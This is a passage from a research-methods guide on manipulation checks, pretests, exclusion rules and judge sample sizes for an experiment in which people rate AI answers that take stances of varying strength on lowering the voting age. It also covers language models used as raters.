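Misreadings are fairly easy to define when a study compares two very different answers. On a ladder, raters can fail the check at the middle levels by rating the stance either too strong or too weak. A rater who gives level 2 a strength of 8 out of 10 may have missed the sentence that grants the objections real weight, or noticed it and thought it insincere. Another who gives it a 2 may think that sentence took back most of the recommendation. A rule that passes only ratings between 4 and 6 would exclude both raters, along with many of the opponents who see level 2 as extreme. The same kind of rule would exclude fewer people at level 4, where both supporters and opponents tend to see a strong stance.

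The nuclear experiment shows how this can change the shape of a result. In the original study, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) told Americans about a terrorist laboratory that could be attacked with a nuclear or a conventional strike. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance. Participants then had to say whether the nuclear option was equally, moderately more or much more effective, and the researchers dropped those who answered incorrectly. Support for a nuclear strike rose steeply with each increase in its advantage.

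Aronow and colleagues repeated the study with 2,730 people and kept everyone. Support at the middle level was now practically the same as at the top. The people whom the original rule would have dropped had seen the moderate advantage as a large one, and excluding them had lowered support at the middle level. Their replies are hard to call errors, because the text did not describe 90% against 70% as only a moderate difference. If the voting-age researcher dropped raters who thought level 2 was strong, quality scores could similarly appear to fall steadily along the ladder when most of the fall came before level 2.

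Bounds also become much less useful as levels are added, because an always-passer must pass at every level. Suppose that 20% of raters fail at each level. With two levels, at least 60% must be always-passers, and the researcher trims up to 25% of passers from each group. With five levels, every rater might fail at exactly one, leaving no always-passers. Under Aronow and colleagues' formula, the only limits on the effect are then the ends of the scale. Even if only 10% fail at each of the five levels, the researcher would have to trim up to 44% of passers from each group. In the nuclear replication, few people failed in two of the three conditions, but the bounds still overlapped for all three.

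When a study uses a ladder of stance strengths, it is better not to set a pass mark for the strength check. The researcher can report the average and spread of perceived strength at each level, and use them to judge the ladder instead of the rater. Raters can still be wrong about which side an answer takes, though at level 1 the researcher should accept "neither" as well as "lowering".

### What to preregister

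A researcher who chooses an exclusion rule after seeing the scores can pick the one that gives the neatest result, even without meaning to. Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data, prevents this. For the voting-age study, the plan could include the following rules.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Main result | Compare all raters by the answer that chance assigned to them |
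| Exclusions | Drop only raters who fail a check before the first answer, and state how many attempts they get |
| Wrong or unsure replies to the side question | Keep the scores, and report the share of such replies at each level for supporters, opponents and undecided raters |
| Strength check | Set no pass mark, and state the smallest acceptable step between levels |
| Additional estimates | Calculate bounds for levels 0 and 4 only, and state the assumptions behind any instrumental-variables estimate |
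| Technical failures | Report how many raters each level lost |

Technical failures belong on the list because they can also unbalance the groups. Kim and colleagues excluded 65 people after software errors, with losses ranging from 2.0% to 4.3% across their four conditions. They found no statistically significant differences between these rates. Losses this small are unlikely to cause a large bias.

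*Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026), an experiment on how video presents congresswomen, is a good model for reporting exclusions. Participants had to pass an audio check before random assignment, and those who failed twice never entered the experiment. The researchers preregistered three exclusion rules and reported how many people each one removed. The rules kept 93.7%, 100% and 93.5% of the 3,845 people who completed the study, so readers can see whether the choice of rule changes the results.

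If a journal reviewer asks for an analysis of only the raters who passed the check, the researcher can report it next to the full-sample result, with the pass rate at each level of stance strength. If the two results differ, the researcher should not assume that the one from raters who passed is closer to the truth.

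## Whether a separate pretest can replace the check

In a pretest, the researcher in the voting-age study shows the answers to a separate group of people, called judges, and asks how strongly each answer favors one side. The thousand raters in the main study then score the answers' quality without seeing the strength question.

Hauser and colleagues prefer a separate pretest to a check inside the study. A question that only the judges answer can't change the raters' scores, and the researcher can find weak materials in time to rewrite them. If people can't tell levels 2 and 3 apart, it is much cheaper to learn this from a hundred judges than from a thousand raters. Pretests also suit replications, because a researcher can try the old materials on new people without adding a question to the original procedure.

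Hauser and colleagues add that the judges should resemble the raters and that the pretest should come shortly before the main study, since the same material can strike people differently years later. For AI answers, even a year may be too long. A level 3 answer might seem bold before a national debate about the voting age and ordinary afterwards, and people's sense of how chatbots normally talk depends on which ones they have been using.

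In *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, the researchers piloted an early set of materials but not the ones they later developed for the full study. They excluded 68% of the full study's sample because so many participants failed the manipulation checks. They suspect that the check questions were confusing, in which case the manipulation may have worked on some of the people they excluded. A small pilot of the final materials might have caught this, because it would have tested the check questions too.

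Chester and Lasko (2021) reviewed 348 manipulations in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology* and found that researchers had created the vast majority for a single study without validating them first. Most of the checks researchers used were single self-report questions. Chester and Lasko recommend testing a manipulation before using it, estimating how large its effect is and how long it lasts, and measuring what else it changes.

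*Secondary Benefits of Manipulation Checks* quotes a survey of social psychology by Ejelöv and Luke (2020), which found that researchers rarely analysed replies to manipulation checks except to exclude participants. Ejelöv and Luke also urge researchers to vet their manipulations. Their finding strengthens the case for pretests, because a researcher who would use the check only to drop raters is better off without it.

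### What a pretest leaves open

A pretest can show that people are able to tell the answers apart by stance strength, but not that the raters in the main study did. Pretest judges who know they will have to report how strong an answer's stance is are likely to look for it, while raters who expect to score quality may concentrate on whether the answer is clear and useful.

If nearly all the judges read properly but 30% of the raters skim, the researcher would need a step of about 1.4 points among the judges to get a 1-point step among the raters.

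Mutz and Pemantle (2015), in *Standards for Experimental Research*, give an example of a well-established manipulation that failed. Experimenters had used a standard task to burden people's minds and see whether this changed how much they gave to charity, with very inconsistent results. Kessler and Meier repeated the experiments with the same participant pool, setting and procedure, and found that the task worked as intended only when participants were already somewhat tired from other experiments in the same session. A pretest on the same pool could therefore have given the wrong answer if it had come at a different point in the session. Similarly, a pretest judge who reads one voting-age answer in a three-minute survey may notice more than a rater who reaches it after twenty minutes of other questions.

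Seetahul, Elsherif and colleagues, in *What Pilot Studies Can (and Cannot) Do for Validity in Psychological Research*, likewise warn that a pilot's findings may no longer hold if the main study recruits people elsewhere or changes the instructions. They treat piloting as a way to find problems early, not as a guarantee.

These limits matter most when the main study finds no effect. If all five answers average 4.6 for quality, a successful pretest makes it unlikely that the answers were too similar for anyone to tell apart, but it doesn't show whether the raters in the main study were paying attention. If the average score is lower at level 4 than at level 0, at least some raters must have noticed a difference between the answers, and the pretest makes it plausible that the difference they noticed was strength.

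The researcher can narrow the gap by running the pretest like the main study, with judges scoring the answer's quality before they learn that the study is about the strength of its stance. In the pretest in *Secondary Benefits of Manipulation Checks*, participants rated a nursing home's performance and only then, on a new page, said who owned it. Only 26.8% correctly chose "public or government owned" when the home was described as "public", and only 46.5% did with the clearer wording, "government owned". If participants had known that the study was about ownership, they would probably have done better, and the researchers would have been too optimistic about the main study.

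Even a pretest that rehearses the experiment uses different people from those who rate the answers in the main study. Mutz and Pemantle see no drawback, other than the time it takes, to giving the raters themselves a manipulation check after the outcome is measured. Raters may have forgotten their first impression by then, but when each person scores only one answer, a late check still gives more direct evidence than such a pretest and needs no extra participants.

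### Expert judges

Three specialists reviewed Yu and Rau's materials before participants saw them. They considered whether the five responses to each scenario differed meaningfully in sycophancy and whether the levels could be told apart.

Three expert judges can establish the order of a ladder fairly well. If the researcher shuffles the five voting-age answers and removes the labels, a judge who can't see any difference between them has a 1 in 120 chance of putting them in the intended order. If all three judges succeed working separately, luck is a very unlikely explanation. Their orderings reveal little about how large the steps seem to ordinary raters, though, because experts read closely and already know what the researcher means by stance strength.

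Judges who helped design the materials are even less useful. For *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?*, an experiment on gender stereotypes in health messages, the five researchers who designed the study independently identified the theoretical idea behind each message. They agreed perfectly, but this mostly shows that they remembered the plan. They then asked eight outside experts, and ran five pilot tests in all. They had first tried putting the checks in the main questionnaire, but its length tired participants.

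### Judges from the raters' population

People from the same population as the raters are the best judges of perceived strength. The researcher should recruit them through the same website, under the same entry requirements, and bar them from the main study.

The researcher should ask judges for their positions on the voting age before they read anything, as in the main study. A pretest that draws mostly supporters could hide opponents' difficulty in telling the top levels apart, so it is best to recruit fixed numbers of supporters, opponents and undecided judges. The researcher can then weight the averages to match the sample expected in the main study.

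Judges can also answer questions about politeness, certainty and thoroughness that would be risky to ask raters who still have answers to score. Perdue and Summers recommend checking for such confounds as well as for the intended difference, both before and during an experiment. Using separate groups of judges to rate strength and politeness keeps a judge's rating of one from influencing her rating of the other.

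### Language models as judges

After people had rated their responses, Yu and Rau had four language models rate the same responses: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 and Doubao Seed 1.8. For each rating, a model received a scenario, one response and the six statements about sycophancy. The prompt didn't include the intended level or any earlier ratings as examples. Each model rated every response 100 times, with a setting that let its output vary between runs, so each response received 400 model ratings.

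The models' average ratings rose through the five levels, as people's had, and clearly separated the sycophantic responses from the milder ones. But Yu and Rau also found that the models were calibrated differently, so a given rating from a model did not correspond to the same rating from a person. The models' ratings were a reasonable guide to the order of the levels but not to the distances between them. A researcher who needs to know whether raters will see a step of 2 points or 0.3 points can't learn this from the models alone.

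The 400 ratings come from four models run 100 times each, so they are not equivalent to ratings from 400 judges. If a model rates level 3 a point higher than people do, running it 100 times makes its average more precise but doesn't remove the error. Averaging over the four models helps only if their errors differ.

The six statements were also more strongly correlated in the models' ratings than in people's. Cronbach's alpha was above .99 for each model, which implies an average correlation between statements of at least .94, compared with about .72 for people. This could mean that the models barely distinguished "aligned with my point of view" from "performative or exaggerated" praise. But part of the gap must arise because repeated runs of one model vary less than different people do.

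A model's ratings are consistent because it has no stake in the voting age and doesn't skim, but the researcher also wants to know how supporters, opponents and careless readers will see the answers. If opponents can't tell the top three levels apart, a model's single average per level won't show it. Model ratings also depend heavily on the instructions. A model using the assertiveness scale that gives top marks for taking no position could produce very consistent ratings that are useless for measuring stance strength.

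Models are most useful when there are too many answers for people to judge. Stray and colleagues checked whether their 1,600 generated answers followed the assigned format. A pretest with 60 judges per answer would have required 96,000 judgements. A researcher with that many answers could have people judge a random hundred, estimate how model ratings relate to human ones, and use models to rate the rest. Yu and Rau likewise advise anyone using their scale for audits to include human validation or several models instead of relying on one.

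Models can also rate text produced during the main study, such as the conversations in a chat experiment, but they cannot rate what participants noticed in it.

### How many judges the voting-age study needs

The sample size depends on what the researcher wants to detect. Seetahul and colleagues note that a small pilot can be enough if a manipulation is only worth using when its effect is obvious. If the average gap between levels 0 and 4 is 7 points and judges' ratings have a standard deviation of 2, five judges per answer would put the true gap between about 4 and 10 points. Ten people can therefore show that levels 0 and 4 differ, but adjacent levels are harder to tell apart.

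Suppose each judge reads one answer, and let *d* be the step between two levels in standard deviations. The number of judges per level that gives an 80% chance of a significant result is

*n* = 2 × (2.8 ÷ *d*)².

With a standard deviation of 2 points, a step of 0.5 standard deviations is 1 point and a step of 0.3 is 0.6 points. Detecting these steps requires 63 and 175 judges per level, respectively. For at least an 80% chance that all four steps will be significant, each test needs a 95% chance, so that the four 5% risks of failure add up to no more than 20%. This raises the 2.8 in the formula to 3.605.

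If every judge reads all five answers, the researcher can compare the ratings given by the same judge, which removes the differences between generous and severe judges. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a judge's ratings of neighbouring answers.

| Design and aim | Total judges for steps of 0.5 SD | Total judges for steps of 0.3 SD |
|---|---|---|
| One answer each, 80% chance for any one step | 315 | 875 |
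| One answer each, 80% chance for all four steps | 520 | 1,445 |
| All five answers each, 80% chance for any one step | 32 | 88 |
| All five answers each, 80% chance for all four steps | 52 | 145 |

*Improving Experimental Treatments in Political Science* (2021) recommends designs in which the same person receives several treatments, because they are far more powerful. In a pretest, part of that advantage is misleading, because judges who read five versions of one answer will soon realize that the concessions vary and may simply rank the versions. The differences between versions will therefore probably seem larger to them than to raters who read only one.

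Randomizing the order gives the researcher both kinds of evidence. Each judge gives the first rating after reading only one answer, and the later ratings show whether judges can tell the levels apart when they compare them. With 315 judges, each level comes first for about 63 people. If neighbouring levels differ by 2 points in the full data but by only 0.5 in the first ratings, judges notice the differences mainly when they compare answers, and the manipulation may fail in the main study.

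### Several answers per level

With only one answer per level of stance strength, the researcher can't separate the effect of the level from the effect of other features of that answer's text. *The Development of an Instagram Reel-Based Bystander Intervention Message Among College Students* describes a pilot with three messages in each of four conditions and 34 to 39 judges per message. Judges rated from 1 to 5 whether a message had encouraged them to be an active bystander, someone who steps in to help. The control messages averaged about 3.0, and those in the weakest of the other conditions averaged about 3.9.

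The researchers also compared the highest-rated control message (3.15) with the lowest-rated message from the other conditions (3.74). The averages were in the right order even in this demanding comparison, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about −0.1 to 1.2. The pilot was large enough to compare conditions but too small to show reliably that each message worked as intended.

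For the voting-age study, suppose three writers each produce five answers that differ in stance strength. The researcher recruits 180 judges, and each reads all five answers by one writer in random order. The averages below are invented.

| Level | Writer A | Writer B | Writer C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
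| 3 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

The averages in the last column rise by at least 1 point at every step, so a researcher who looked only at them would accept all fifteen answers. But judges rated writer C's level 2 and level 3 answers as equally strong. Perhaps C mentioned the objections in a tone that made them sound foolish.

### When to rewrite an answer

The researcher should set the rule for keeping or rewriting answers before seeing the ratings. If the smallest acceptable step is 1 point, the researcher could keep a pair of neighbouring answers when the whole confidence interval for their difference is above 1 and rewrite one of them when the whole interval is below 1. Otherwise, the researcher could recruit more judges, up to a fixed maximum.

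With 60 judges per ladder, each interval extends about 0.5 points either side of the estimate. The step from level 2 to level 3 is 1.9 points for writer A (1.4 to 2.4), who can keep both answers unchanged. It is 1.4 points for writer B (0.9 to 1.9), so the researcher needs more judges. It is −0.1 points for writer C (−0.6 to 0.4), so one of the answers has to change. C's step from level 1 to level 2 is 3.5 points, about twice the size of most others, which suggests that the level 2 answer needs rewriting.

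New judges then have to rate the revised answer. If the researcher writes six versions of level 2 and keeps the one whose average rating is closest to the middle of the gap, it will be that close partly by luck, and a second group's average will probably be farther from the middle.

The researcher should not choose between versions by their quality scores, even if a pilot collects them. Seetahul and colleagues warn against "stimulus hacking", in which researchers try many materials and keep those that produce large effects without reporting the search. The level 4 version with the largest drop in quality scores might be the rudest one. If so, the main study would find a real drop, but it would come from rudeness rather than stance strength. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pilot Studies* also advises against treating a pilot as a miniature test of the hypothesis.

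Choosing answers by their perceived strength is legitimate if researchers report it. Seetahul and colleagues want articles to state whether researchers ran pilots and how the results shaped the study. For a strength ladder, that would include how many versions of each answer the judges saw and why the researchers rejected some.

### Asking a random fifth of the raters

A compromise is to pretest the ladder and then give the strength check to a random fifth of the raters in the main study. The other four fifths never see the check, so it can't affect their scores, and the raters' answers to it still come from the study's own population under its own conditions.

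In the voting-age study this would mean 200 raters, or 40 per level. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the confidence interval for the difference between two levels would be about ±0.9 points. That is precise enough to confirm a 7-point rise from level 0 to level 4, but not to distinguish a 1-point step from no step. With about 12 opponents per level, the interval for a step among opponents would be ±1.6 points, too wide to tell whether they perceived the levels differently from other raters.

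If the check comes before the quality score, the researcher should base the main result on the 800 raters who didn't get the check, which makes the standard errors about 12% larger. Comparing raters who did and didn't get the check also gives a rough test of reactivity, but a weaker one than a four-group test with equal groups. The comparison could reliably detect an effect of the check only if it were about 1 point or more on the quality scale, which is larger than the 0.6-point drop the study is designed to detect.

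The voting-age study doesn't need this compromise, because it can safely put the check after each rater's only score, and asking all thousand raters gives much better data. The random fifth makes more sense when people rate answers continuously, with no final score after which to ask, as when annotators work through hundreds of answers for a developer. With 7,434 raters, a fifth would be nearly 1,500 people. Even if each of them answered the check for only one level, the interval for a step would extend about 0.3 points either side.

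The same idea can shorten a questionnaire that would otherwise tire people. The researcher could randomly split the raters into five equal groups and ask each group one extra question about a different property (strength, politeness, certainty, accuracy or thoroughness). Each property would then have only 40 ratings per level, too few to rule out a modest confound, so the more precise evidence would have to come from the pretest.

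The table matches the purposes of a check to the methods that can serve them.

| What the researcher wants to show | Method that can show it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The answers differ in strength | A pretest with judges from the raters' population, after experts or language models have screened the order | Judges may read more carefully than raters |
| The raters noticed the difference | A strength check in the main study, after the only or last score, or for a random fifth if rating is continuous | A late reply may reflect the score or a faded memory, and a fifth of the raters may be too few to test each step |
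| Nothing else that matters differs | Word counts, pretest ratings of properties such as politeness and certainty, and ladders by several writers | No list of properties is complete, and committed answers must leave out some arguments |
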